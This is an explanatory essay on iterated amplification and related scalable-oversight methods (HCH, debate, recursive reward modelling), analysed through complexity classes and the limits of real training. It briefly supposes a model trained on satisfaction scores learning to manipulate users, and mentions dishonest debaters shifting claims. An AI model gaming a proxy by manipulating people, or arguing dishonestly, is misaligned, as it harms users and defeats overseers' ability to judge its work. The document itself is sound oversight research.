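# Iterated Amplification as Scalable Oversight: Complexity Theory and Experiments

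## How iterated amplification works and what complexity theory measures

Iterated amplification is a method for training an AI model on tasks that no person can demonstrate or judge alone. A person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of the model, the model learns to give those answers by itself, and the improved model then helps the person with harder questions. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described the method at OpenAI in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. Iterated amplification is one form of scalable oversight, a group of methods that let a weaker supervisor reliably supervise a system on tasks the supervisor could not judge unaided.

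### Tasks without a training signal

Training a model requires a way to tell how well it is doing. For Go, a program can do this because the rules determine who won. For many other tasks, a person does it, either by showing what to do (labelling an image, steering a robot arm) or by judging the model's attempts. Christiano and colleagues focus on the remaining tasks, such as making economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot do these jobs or take in enough information to judge how well someone else has done them. One could wait to see how the economy grows over the years after a policy takes effect, but a model would learn very slowly from such delayed feedback.

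Developers often fall back on a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with what they want. For example, user satisfaction might be a fair proxy for long-term benefit to society. But a model trained heavily to raise satisfaction scores may learn to manipulate users, which raises the scores without benefiting society. Iterated amplification is an attempt to build a training signal for tasks whose goals are hard to measure, using judgements that a person can make.

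### The loop

In iterated amplification, a human overseer, H, splits questions up and combines the answers, and an assistant model, X, is trained. In the amplification step, H answers a question with help from several copies of X. H thinks of a useful subquestion, a copy of X answers it, H thinks of another, and after a fixed number of these H answers the original question. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for the team of H and the copies. In the distillation step, X learns to give the team's answers directly, without subquestions. In the simplest version, this is ordinary supervised learning, with the questions as inputs and the team's answers as targets.

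One of their examples is choosing the better of two designs for a city's public transport. Suppose each design is hundreds of pages long. A simplified run of the loop might go as follows.

In round one, X is untrained and its answers are noise, so the overseer in effect works alone. She can offer only a snap judgement on the big question. But the training questions also include small ones that she answers well, such as how often the number 5 bus runs under plan A, or what the last tunnel of this length cost. After distillation, X can answer small questions like these.

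In the second round, she takes a question of medium difficulty, such as which plan leaves passengers waiting longer. She asks copies of X how often each main line runs under each plan and how common delays are, gives the busy lines more weight, and reaches an answer that X could not have given by itself. Distillation then trains X to produce such answers in a single step.

By round three, the overseer can answer the big question. She asks one copy of X which plan serves passengers better, another which costs less to build and maintain, and another what could go badly wrong with each. Each copy can now give the kind of answer that took a whole team one round earlier. To combine the answers, she also has to make value judgements, such as how to weigh a shorter wait against years of construction noise. X is meant to learn these judgements from her answers along with the facts, because nobody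 has separately written down what a good transport system is.

The work behind each answer grows quickly. If the overseer asks five subquestions each time and distillation loses nothing, an answer from X combines the work of one overseer after the first round, 1 + 5 = 6 after the second, 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 after the third, and about 2.4 million after the tenth. Christiano and colleagues therefore describe the end product, if all goes well, as a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H.

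In real training, amplification and distillation run at the same time instead of in three separate rounds, so X's training target changes as X improves. Human time is scarce, so a second model learns to predict how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and it replaces her on most questions. The training questions have to include subquestions as well as the questions people care about, because otherwise the copies of X would face questions unlike any they had trained on. The tree of subquestions is used only to produce training data. The finished model answers in a single pass and may reach its answer by a quite different route, so its reasoning may be hard to follow even though each of the overseer's steps was easy to follow.

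The loop resembles the training of AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess. AlphaZero's search through possible moves plays better than its network alone, and the network learns to imitate the search. But the rules of the game give AlphaZero an outside score, which amplification lacks. If the overseer regularly combines subanswers badly, the loop will teach X to do the same.

### HCH, and the two claims behind the method

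If distillation were perfect, repeating the loop would lead X to answer every question exactly as the team does, so that X = Amplify^H(X). This is a fixed point, meaning that another round would change nothing. Paul Christiano calls it HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, an overseer consults copies of herself, each of whom consults further copies, forming an infinite tree. Hubinger (2020) explains in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* that reaching HCH would require a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. HCH is an ideal for reasoning about the method, and no one expects to build it.

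In a comment on paulfchristiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), the post where Christiano gives the definition, a reader called cousin_it pointed out that the process probably has many fixed points and that some might be weird. For example, if the overseer passes every question on unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, any answer is consistent with the equation. To avoid this, the overseer has to split questions into smaller ones until the process ends, and arguments about HCH generally assume that she does.

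Theorists also distinguish weak HCH, in which overseers send one another short messages, from strong HCH, in which a message may also contain pointers. A pointer is a reference to a text of any size that the receiver can open and read piece by piece. Allowing pointers has a large effect on what the tree can compute.

The method rests on two claims, either of which could be false even if the other is true. The decomposition claim is that an overseer coordinating several copies of X can do better than one copy of X. Christiano and colleagues call this their key assumption and compare it to the fact that organisations often outperform individuals. In some ways the copies are easier to organise than people, because they have no careers or rivalries and can work one after another without harm. The teamwork can also be inefficient. If ten copies together do ten per cent better than one, X can still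 learn from them. However, Hubinger raises the possibility that some hard problems can be solved only through flashes of intuition, which a tree of people working on pieces might never reproduce. The 2018 experiments on toy algorithms don't settle whether the decomposition claim is true, because a hand-written program split the problems into pieces.

The distillation claim is that X, once trained, keeps what the team gained. If the team does ten per cent better than X alone but training then loses twelve per cent of the team's quality, the new X would be slightly worse than the old one (1.10 × 0.88 ≈ 0.97), and further rounds would make it worse still. X also has to keep the overseer's value judgements, and a loss there might be harder to notice than a wrong figure for the cost of a tunnel.

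### Complexity classes

Complexity theory lets researchers study the first claim separately from the second. They assume perfect training and ask which problems the overseer and the models could then solve. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the research agenda of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), says theorists want to know under what conditions an oversight method settles into good behaviour, when it provably cannot work, and how large its errors can get.

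Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the size of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs for an input of length n is at most some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Exponential functions such as 2^n grow much faster. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2^n is about 10^30, more steps than any computer could take. A complexity class is the set of problems solvable within a given limit on time, memory or some other resource. Six of these classes matter for oversight.

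| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Problems where, if the answer is yes, a short piece of evidence exists that an algorithm can check in polynomial time | Does this social network contain k people who are all friends with one another? |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the first player force a win from this position in Go, given a polynomial limit on turns? |
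| EXP | Problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time | Does this program halt within T steps, where T is a number written in ordinary digits? |
| NEXP | As NP, but with exponentially long evidence and exponential time to check it | The friends question, for a network too large to write out, which a short program describes by telling whether any two people are friends |
| R | Problems that an algorithm can solve at all, given enough time | Is this statement about whole numbers true, if it uses addition but no multiplication? |

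The friends problem comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the theorists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch. Finding 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with each other seems to require something close to trying every group of 300, and there are far too many groups to try, but checking a proposed group is easy. A fast algorithm for this problem, or for any of tens of thousands of others, would give a fast algorithm for all of them. Theorists call these problems NP-complete.

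Each class in the table contains the ones above it. PSPACE contains NP because an algorithm can try every possible piece of evidence in turn, reusing the same polynomial amount of memory each time. EXP contains PSPACE because a machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many states, so it must either halt within exponential time or loop forever.

Showing that the larger class is strictly larger requires a separate proof, which exists for P and EXP. In outline, it uses the task of taking a program's text, n characters long, running the program on that text for 2^n steps, and then giving the opposite of its answer. An exponential-time algorithm can do this. Suppose a polynomial-time program could too. If we pad its text with comments until 2^n exceeds its running time, and then run it on that padded text, it will finish within the allotted steps. It would then have to give the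 opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So no polynomial-time program can do the task, and P differs from EXP. Similar arguments separate NP from NEXP, and R from everything above it in the table.

The best-known gap, between P and NP, is still unproved. AI systems settled many open problems in this field in the autumn of 2026, so any list of open problems needs a date. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had released solutions to 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, none of which brought P versus NP closer to an answer. A refutation of the exponential time hypothesis followed later that month. The hypothesis states that any algorithm for 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, needs time 2^(cn) for some fixed c above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential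 Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm is faster than that bound allows, but its running time still grows faster than any polynomial, so it does not put 3-SAT in P. In November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. After that result, Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. Computational Complexity still described P versus NP as open on 3 December.

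We can infer how recently two of the other gaps were still unproven. If P equalled NP, then EXP would equal NEXP, since padding an input with exponentially many blanks turns exponential time into polynomial time. A proof that EXP differs from NEXP would therefore also have shown that P differs from NP, so there was no such proof by early December. The evidence for P against PSPACE is less direct. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) called that theorem the year's most important result in complexity so far, and it is hard to believe that a proof separating P from PSPACE would have ranked below it.

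If an oversight method lets a polynomial-time overseer get right answers to everything in EXP, she can provably solve problems she couldn't solve alone. If the method reaches only PSPACE, the gain depends on P ≠ PSPACE, which nearly every theorist believes.

### Oracles, and the overseer as an algorithm

An oracle is a black box that an algorithm can query. Each query counts as one step, however hard the question is. In the theory of amplification, the assistant model is an oracle for the overseer. She must write subquestions and combine the answers in polynomial time, but there is no limit on the work that goes into producing those answers.

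Oracles can also stand for people. Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* models an AI system as carrying out a computation whose steps a human can judge, with an oracle supplying the human judgements. This is a sensible way to model a person, because we can ask people questions but can't write out their judgement as a formula. It also rules out some shortcuts, such as relying on the theorem IP = PSPACE, which says that a single all-powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker who tosses coins of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The proof rewrites the problem as algebra, which can't be done to an oracle. As Computational Complexity notes, the proof does not relativise, meaning that it fails to carry over when everyone involved has access to the same oracle. An oversight result that used this theorem to avoid needing a second model to argue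 the other side would therefore be of doubtful use with a human checker.

In debate, another oversight method, two models argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proved that debate can settle any question in PSPACE if the judge runs in polynomial time and both debaters play optimally.

To prove that theorem, they replaced the human with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, also called H, and later theorists of amplification have done the same. Polynomial time is the usual model of feasible computation and does not depend on the details of the machine. A polynomial-time procedure that calls another one a polynomial number of times on inputs of polynomial length also still runs in polynomial time. The choice fits the kinds of training signal too. A model that learns from H's own answers can learn to solve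 problems in P. If H only judges answers, the model searches for an answer x that H will accept, which is the pattern of NP. Tasks beyond human judgement correspond to problems harder than NP, and the question for any oversight method is how far beyond NP it can reach.

Hubinger's *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* makes that question precise. A training method "accesses" a class if, for every problem in the class, H has some polynomial-time strategy such that any model that is optimal under that strategy answers correctly. The strategy may differ from problem to problem, so a proof that a method accesses a class shows that a suitable overseer exists, but not that a given person would find the right way to split the question. H also need not be able to verify the answer, in which case she can trust it only if she already knows that the model is optimal.

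Irving and colleagues say that their complexity arguments are "analogies only" and that they do not expect practical machine learning to achieve all of PSPACE. A commenter on Hubinger's post noted that they could solve any satisfiability problem with fewer than ten clauses, although the general problem is NP-complete, but could not multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. As the commenter put it, "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits". A person might have an afternoon for the transport question, and theorems about growth with n cannot be used to determine whether that is enough. The analogy can show how a checker of fixed, modest ability might get reliable answers from something far stronger, and whether the method has a limit that even perfect training would not remove.

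## Which problems amplification could answer if training were perfect

Showing that amplification accesses a complexity class, in Hubinger's sense, requires finding a polynomial-time strategy for H under which every optimal model answers correctly. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* assumes that the model can be as powerful as necessary and that H can consult it as an oracle during training.

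In amplification, X is optimal if its training penalty is zero on every question. The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that X gives to the team's answer, so it is zero only if X gives that answer with certainty. An X that does this on every question has reached HCH. We can therefore work out what an optimal X would answer by replacing every copy of X with another overseer who follows the same strategy and finding what the tree returns. We can't learn from this whether a real model could get near the optimum.

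### A formula with three variables

Take the following claim, in which every variable is either true or false. There is a value of x such that, for every value of y, there is a value of z that makes this formula true:

(x or y) and (y or z) and (not y or not z)

A claim of this kind is a quantified Boolean formula. To settle it, the overseer can take the first variable without a value and ask one copy of X about the case where it is true and another about the case where it is false. If "there is" introduces the variable, she answers yes when at least one copy returns yes (OR). If "for every" introduces it, she answers yes only when both do (AND). Once all the variables have values, she checks the formula herself.

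| x | y | Formula if z is true | Formula if z is false | Is there a suitable z? (OR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | false | true | yes |
| true | false | true | false | yes |
| false | true | false | true | yes |
| false | false | false | false | no |

When x is true, both values of y get a yes, so AND gives yes. When x is false, one value of y gets a no, so AND gives no. The overseer at the top combines these two answers with OR and gets yes, so the claim is true.

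The tree has a depth of 3 and contains 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 questions, including the original. With 50 variables, the depth is 50 and the number of questions is 2^51 − 1, or about 2.25 quadrillion. Each overseer's job is still easy, because they only write out the formula twice, once with the next variable set to true and once with it set to false, and combine the two answers.

If distillation is perfect, each round of training adds one level to the tree that X stands in for. After the first round, X can check formulas with no open variables, after the second it can check formulas with one, and so on. The small formula takes four rounds and the large one takes 51.

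A standard theorem shows that H can rewrite any problem in PSPACE, in polynomial time, as a quantified formula with polynomially many variables. She can then apply the strategy above, so amplification can solve any problem in PSPACE. A tree of polynomial depth can't solve problems outside PSPACE, because a machine with polynomial memory could work through the whole tree one branch at a time, storing only the questions that are still open. In the 50-variable case, the machine would visit quadrillions of questions but never store more than 51 at once. Irving and colleagues were referring to this equivalence when they described amplification as recursion of polynomial depth, which is one way to define PSPACE.

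If the depth is constant, the tree contains only polynomially many questions, so amplification can solve only problems in P. HCH, by contrast, has no depth limit.

### Passing the tape along

Hubinger's own proof for PSPACE uses a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a fixed list of states, a tape divided into cells, and a head that sits over one cell. At each step, a rule determines the symbol to write, the new state, and a move of at most one cell, based on the current state and the symbol under the head. For any problem in PSPACE, some Turing machine solves it using polynomially many cells.

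The overseer receives a description of the machine's whole situation, meaning its state, the symbol under the head, and the tape on either side. She carries out one step. If the machine has now accepted or rejected, she reports that. Otherwise she writes out the new situation, asks one copy of X whether the machine will accept or reject from there, and repeats the answer. We can prove that this works by induction on the number of steps left. She is right when the machine is about to halt, and if X is right with k steps left, then she is right with k + 1.

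Here the overseers form a chain, since each asks only one subquestion. The chain can be extremely long, because a machine with polynomial memory may run for exponentially many steps. To find the machine's state after 2^100 steps with a shorter chain, the overseer can ask one copy for the state after half of the steps, then ask another copy to start from that state and find the state after the other half. This reduces the depth from 2^100 to 100. Irving and colleagues use the same halving in debate, where one debater gives the machine's state at the halfway point and the other says which half contains an error.

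### Asking about one step and one cell

A machine that runs for exponential time can fill exponentially many tape cells, too many to fit in a message, but the overseer can still ask about one cell at a time. Her strategy for EXP uses two kinds of question. She can ask for the machine's state and the symbol under its head after step i, or for the symbol j cells away from the head after step i.

An overseer can answer any question about step i of a Turing machine's computation by asking about step i − 1. Suppose the machine is adding one to a binary number and is in a state called "carry". In this state, when the head reads a 1, the machine writes a 0, moves the head one cell left and stays in "carry". To describe the machine after step 1,000,000, the overseer asks copies of X about step 999,999. She learns that the machine was in "carry", with its head on a 1 and a 0 in the cell to the left.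 She applies the rule and answers that the machine is now in "carry" with its head on a 0.

Another overseer has to say which symbol is two cells to the right of the head after step 1,000,000. She first asks for the state and symbol at step 999,999, and from these she works out that the head then moved one cell left. The cell was therefore one to the right of the head a step earlier, so she asks a copy of X which symbol that cell held then.

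Every subquestion concerns an earlier step, so the tree ends at step 0, where the overseer can read the answer off the input. (Hubinger's write-up mistakenly starts the machine on a blank tape, but writing the input on the tape easily fixes this.) To answer the original question, H computes an upper bound on the number of steps the machine takes to halt, and asks for its state after that many steps.

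This works because a number can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it. 2^100 has only 31 digits, so a fairly short question can specify any one of an exponential number of steps or cells. Weak HCH, in which overseers exchange only short messages, therefore accesses EXP. The original version of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* listed it as accessing only PSPACE. A commenter sketched the stronger argument, Hubinger replied that he had already been working on a version of it, and the post now has a note saying its list is out of date.

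Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, arrived at nearly the same recursion from a different starting point. They study language models that can call themselves on a subtask. Each call runs in a fresh context and returns only its answer. They prove that if such a model can attend to S(n) tokens at once, where S(n) is at least the length of the input, it can solve any problem solvable in time exponential in S(n).

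They also bound the number of calls. Without stored answers, simulating T steps may take on the order of 4^T calls. For a thousand steps that is about 10^602 calls, but there are only about a million different questions to ask, because the head can have moved at most t cells after t steps. Yang and colleagues point out that storing the answers would remove most of the repetition. In amplification, a perfectly trained X serves the same purpose, because it answers a question directly each time the question recurs.

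Yang and colleagues give a second proof, which is closer to the formula with three variables. A quantified formula is in effect a game in which one player chooses values for the "there is" variables and the other for the "for every" variables. If the game can last exponentially many moves, while each position still fits into polynomial memory, then finding the winner is as hard as anything in EXP, by a classical theorem of Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. The overseer's strategy hardly changes. She asks two copies of X about the two possible next positions, and combines their answers with OR on one player's turn and AND on the other's. Go, for example, belongs to PSPACE when the number of turns has a polynomial limit, but Yang and colleagues note that the general game, on boards of any size, is among the hardest problems in EXP.

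Even a cleverer overseer almost certainly could not reach all of EXP with a tree of polynomial depth. Everything such a tree can do is in PSPACE, and few theorists believe that PSPACE equals EXP. So if every round of training adds one level, polynomially many rounds would only get X to PSPACE, even with perfect distillation. The EXP result describes the fixed point, and the loop as described might take exponentially many rounds to reach it.

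### Pointers

Strong HCH allows messages to contain pointers, and Hubinger uses them to return to the simpler method of passing the tape along. The tape is now a linked list, in which every cell holds a symbol and pointers to its neighbours. The overseer receives the machine's state, the symbol under the head, and one pointer to each side of the tape. She opens the pointer she needs, carries out one step, and passes on updated pointers. Apart from copying out the original problem, this takes her constant time, even if the tape is too long for anyone to read.

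This argument works for any machine that halts on every input, no matter how much time or memory it uses. So strong HCH accesses R, the class of all problems that an algorithm can solve.

The proof requires an unusual kind of pointer. An ordinary pointer is a numerical address, which has to get longer as the number of cells grows. If H had to read the digits, the polynomial limit would apply again and she would again be limited to problems in EXP. She needs pointers that she can follow without reading them out, and she has to be sure that nobody has tampered with the text they point to. X must also respond correctly to structures of unlimited size. No physical computer has unlimited memory, so I would not read much into the step from EXP to R, except that it shows weak HCH was limited by its short messages.

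### Why weak HCH stops at EXP

Hubinger's proofs show that a method reaches at least a certain class. For weak HCH, an argument that Yang and colleagues give for their recursive models also implies a matching upper bound. If no message is longer than L characters, the number of possible questions is roughly 2 to the power of some multiple of L, and an algorithm can list them in a table with a blank space beside each.

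The algorithm goes through the table and simulates H on each question. When H asks a subquestion, the algorithm looks up the answer. If that answer is still blank, it leaves the current question blank and moves on. On the first pass it fills in the questions that H answers without help, on the next pass the questions that depend only on those, and so on until a pass changes nothing. Each pass that changes the table fills at least one blank, so there can't be more of these passes than questions. With messages of up to 20 binary digits, for example, the table has about two million entries, and the algorithm simulates H at most about four trillion times. If L is a polynomial in the length of the original question, the total time is exponential. Everything that weak HCH can answer is therefore in EXP.

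The bound has two conditions. One is that a single polynomial, fixed in advance, limits the length of messages throughout the tree. It isn't enough for every overseer to run in time polynomial in the length of her question, because each could still make her subquestion one character longer than her own question, and after enough levels the messages could be of any length. The overseers could then pass along a growing tape, and weak HCH would reach R without pointers.

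The other condition is that the recursion ends. If an overseer asks a question that leads back to itself, the algorithm never answers it. Yang and colleagues encountered this problem when they labelled positions in 4×4 Go. They worked backwards from finished games, marking a position as a win or a loss if one player could force that result. This left some positions unmarked because neither player could force a win, and the researchers treated those as draws.

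### Training on scores

In approval-based amplification, the overseer H scores X's answers instead of supplying answers for X to copy. In Hubinger's proof for this method, H works out her own answer with the help of copies of X, as before, and gives X's answer a better score the closer it is to hers. X scores best by matching her answer, so the optimum is the same as under imitation. H must be able to measure the distance between two answers in polynomial time, which she can do if both have polynomial length.

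Recursive reward modelling adds a reward model, which learns to predict the scores that a person gives with the help of AI assistants. An agent then trains to get high scores from the reward model. Hubinger considers the simplest case, in which each episode is a single action. If the reward model predicts perfectly, the agent is in effect training on H's own scores, so the previous argument applies. The researchers who proposed the method had shown only that it accesses NP, and the proof through amplification raises that to EXP.

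People can often judge an answer they could not have produced, which is the usual reason for collecting scores, but these proofs do not use that ability. Using it would help a shallow tree, since judging alone is enough to solve problems in NP. But the methods could still solve only problems in EXP, as long as the same limits on messages hold, because the algorithm with the table has enough time to try every answer of polynomial length and keep the one with the best score.

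### Debate follows one branch

The three-variable formula can also be settled by debate. Alice argues that the claim is true and chooses x and z, while Bob argues that it is false and chooses y. Alice sets x to true. Whatever value Bob then picks for y, Alice picks the opposite for z, and the judge checks the formula with those values and rules for Alice. The judge looks at only three choices, whereas amplification used 15 questions. With 50 variables, the judge would look at 50 choices, and amplification would use 2.25 quadrillion questions.

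This is the idea behind Irving and colleagues' theorem that debate equals PSPACE. H can turn any problem in PSPACE into a quantified formula, so two debaters who play optimally can settle it in polynomially many moves. Conversely, a machine with polynomial memory can search through all possible debates to find the winner. If the number of moves is fixed instead of growing with the input, debate covers one level of the polynomial hierarchy. One move gives NP, two moves give the next level up, and so on.

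Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number. In amplification, the overseer splits the range in half, asks two copies of X for the count in each half, and adds the results. In debate, Alice states the total and the count for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong, and Bob says which. They repeat this on that half until a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

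The judge may need to do even less than this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that a judge can decide any problem in PSPACE with a number of queries that grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For a million-bit input, the logarithm is about 20. The exact class is PSPACE/poly, which also allows a polynomial amount of advice that depends on the input's length but not its content.

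Debate also makes different demands on the overseer. Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing the best holiday destination when a person can compare only two places at a time. In a debate, Alice names a place, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the judge compares them. An amplification tree has to compare the places in pairs, as in a knockout tournament, so a thousand places take ten levels. More importantly, the overseer in amplification has to think of the right subquestions herself, whereas in debate Bob has to find the weak point, and he may be much better at that than she is. However, the theorem assumes two optimal opponents with unlimited computing power, although *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols that limit the work an honest debater has to do.

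In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a stronger form of debate with cross-examination. A debater can question several copies of the opponent, which can't communicate with one another, and show the judge any conflicting answers. They introduced the rule because dishonest debaters kept changing what they claimed to have meant. They report that, in theory, it expands the class of problems debate can answer from PSPACE to NEXP.

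The friends problem on a network too large to write out shows why. Alice claims that some group of a trillion trillion people are all friends with one another. She could never list them for the judge, but Bob can ask one copy of Alice who the 5,000th member is, ask another copy who the 80,000th is, and show the judge that these two aren't friends. Because the copies answer separately, Alice can't adjust the group to suit the question and has to settle on the entire list in advance. In amplification, H's strategy determines every answer in the tree, and no step lets anyone choose a huge solution and then defend it.

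| Method | Class it accesses | What gives it that reach |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an overseer who works alone | P | X copies a polynomial-time procedure |
| Debate | PSPACE | Polynomially many moves by two opponents |
| Amplification (weak HCH) | EXP | Unlimited depth with short messages |
| Approval-based amplification | EXP | The same tree, with H scoring the answers |
| Recursive reward modelling | EXP | The same tree, with a model predicting H's scores |
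| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | A debater must commit to an exponentially large object |
| Amplification with pointers (strong HCH) | R | Unlimited depth and texts of any size |

Debate comes below weak HCH in the table mainly because the theorem limits a debate to polynomially many moves, whereas HCH can be arbitrarily deep. With amplification also limited to polynomial depth, both reach PSPACE, so the table should not be read as a ranking.

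One commenter on Hubinger's post also found the amplification proofs less convincing than the debate proof because they have the overseer simulate a Turing machine, which is not how anyone expects amplification to work in practice. The debate proof relies on narrowing down a disagreement, which is how people hope debate will work. The objection is a fair criticism of Hubinger's proofs, but it has less force against the version with games, where the overseer asks what could follow from each option and combines the answers, much as a person might when thinking through a plan.

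### When human judgement is an oracle

All of these theorems treat H as an algorithm, although an oracle is a better model of a person's judgement. In 2025 Geoffrey Irving proposed that a theorem about oversight is useful only if it relativises, meaning that it still holds when the overseer and the models can all consult the same oracle. Passing this test doesn't prove that a method will work with people, but failing it is a bad sign.

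Most results in complexity theory relativise. In the early 1990s, Fortnow wrote in *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* that every result of the previous two decades had relativised, apart from some on interactive proofs. The main exception is IP = PSPACE, the theorem that a single powerful prover can convince a polynomial-time checker of the answer to any problem in PSPACE.

The proof replaces logic with arithmetic. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x or y" becomes x + y − xy, which gives the right result for all four combinations. The checker then tries randomly chosen values other than 0 and 1, because a false claim that looks right at 0 and 1 will probably fail at other values. In arithmetic modulo 11, for instance, x = 7 and y = 5 give 7 + 5 − 35 = −23, which equals 10.

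We can replace "x or y" with a person's verdict on a transport plan, where x represents whether the plan includes a new tunnel and y represents whether fares go up. She can give a verdict on each of the four combinations, but there is no verdict for x = 7. A cleverer proof would not help either, because Fortnow and Sipser had already constructed an oracle for which some problems in PSPACE have no interactive proof of this kind.

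Debate passes the test. Alice and Bob choose only between true and false, and the judge consults the oracle about the values they chose. This works because, as Fortnow notes, quantified formulas that contain oracle calls are still the hardest problems for a machine with polynomial memory and access to that oracle.

Amplification also does well, because its proofs only call H and don't depend on how she reaches her judgements. In the formula strategy, an overseer who has all the values asks the oracle. When she is passing a tape along and the machine has to query the oracle, the query is written on the tape, so she can make it herself.

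The proof for EXP needs more care because the overseer sees only a few cells at a time. If the machine's question to the oracle has polynomial length, she can collect it one letter at a time from copies of X and then ask it. But a machine with exponential time could write an exponentially long question, which no overseer in weak HCH could read. Fortnow points out the same difficulty in the theorem about long games that underlies Yang and colleagues' second proof. He regards such cases as a problem with how machines get access to the oracle, and advises caution in interpreting them.

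Restricting oracle questions to polynomial length does no harm for oversight, because a person couldn't answer a question too long to read. Under this restriction, the proof for EXP still works and the upper bound still holds. Yang and colleagues state the upper bound for models with access to oracles, and they count the questions to the oracle and its answers towards the limit on messages.

The theorem then applies to an overseer whose judgement nobody can write down. An optimal X would give the same answer as an exponentially long deliberation in which she could be asked short questions at any point. For the city's transport system, the deliberation could cover every possible timetable, and for each one she could be asked whether she would accept a slightly longer wait in return for a cheaper line.

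## What real training loses

The theorems about HCH and related methods describe an assistant model whose training penalty is exactly zero. Nobody will train such a model, so the theorems help in practice only if we know something about how a model behaves when its penalty is close to zero.

### An optimum that no machine can reach

A commenter on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* turned this worry into an argument. At their optimum, amplification, debate and similar methods would solve problems outside P, but nobody can build a machine that solves such problems, so nobody can build one that behaves as the optimum does. The existing safety arguments for these methods all concern the optimum, so they do not show that any model people could actually train is safe.

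Another commenter pointed out that an ordinary laptop can run an exponential-time algorithm, though very slowly. The first premise is better read as saying that no machine of practical size can keep up as questions get longer, which is hard to dispute.

When the argument appeared, Hubinger had listed amplification without pointers as reaching only PSPACE, so for that version the argument depended on the unproved assumption that P differs from PSPACE. The later result for EXP makes that assumption unnecessary, because P has been proved to differ from EXP.

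That proof concerns a single program that handles inputs of every length. If developers train a bigger network whenever the questions get longer, a better model is a family of circuits, one for each input length. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates, and its size is the number of gates. As Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026) note in *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way*, polynomial-size circuits can simulate every polynomial-time algorithm. The reverse is false, because each circuit can contain facts that no single program could work out, much as training stores facts in a network's weights. The proof that P differs from EXP gives a program its own text as input, padded until it is long enough. This doesn't work on circuits, because the padded text goes to a different circuit.

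Theorists expect that polynomial-size circuits can't solve everything in EXP, but they have no proof. A proof would also cover NEXP, which contains EXP, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, listed the NEXP statement among those missing from OpenAI's October release. The November proof that VP ≠ VNP doesn't supply it either, because algebraic circuits, as Computational Complexity explains, could be much weaker than ordinary ones. Circuit lower bounds are hard to prove, and the best that Chukhin and colleagues report for a problem in P is about 3.5 gates per input bit.

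A weaker result needs no conjecture. Kannan proved that for any fixed power of n, such as n^10, some problem in PSPACE needs circuits larger than that. The conjecture is that a single problem in PSPACE needs circuits larger than every fixed power of n. Kannan's theorem is enough to show that if network size grows at any fixed polynomial rate, amplification at its optimum can answer some family of questions that the networks can't.

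Two replies to the commenter's argument came up in the thread. One was that the theorems are analogies, in which P stands for what a person can do. On that reading, the first premise is that nobody can build a machine that solves problems people can't, which is false because strong Go programs do. If the classes are only analogies, though, the theorem about EXP is also no evidence about what a trained X would answer.

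The same person's other reply was that knowing the optimum is still useful. They said they trust a reinforcement learning algorithm more if it provably converges to the best policy given unlimited data and computing power, even though nobody has either. Hubinger agreed that arguments about the optimum might not apply to real models, and said researchers would need guarantees that hold for models that haven't reached it.

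This seems right, but its use is limited. A method with a bad optimum is probably a poor choice, so the theorems give us reason to reject some methods, but much less reason to accept one. If X's average penalty is 0.01, X gives the team's answer with an average probability of at least 99 per cent (e^−0.01 ≈ 0.99), which sounds close to HCH. But we can't tell from the average which questions account for the remaining one per cent, or what happens when a longer piece of reasoning depends on them.

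Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that computing power is the right focus. They expect an AI's advantage over people to come mostly from what it has learned about the world. If a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to solve an NP-hard problem, they think it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature. An X of this kind might do well on real transport questions from cities but fail on specially constructed formulas. Its reliability would then depend on later questions resembling the ones it trained on.

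### One pass in place of a tree

In distillation, X must learn to immediately give answers that a team needed many calls to produce. For the formula with 50 variables, one pass through a network has to replace quadrillions of questions.

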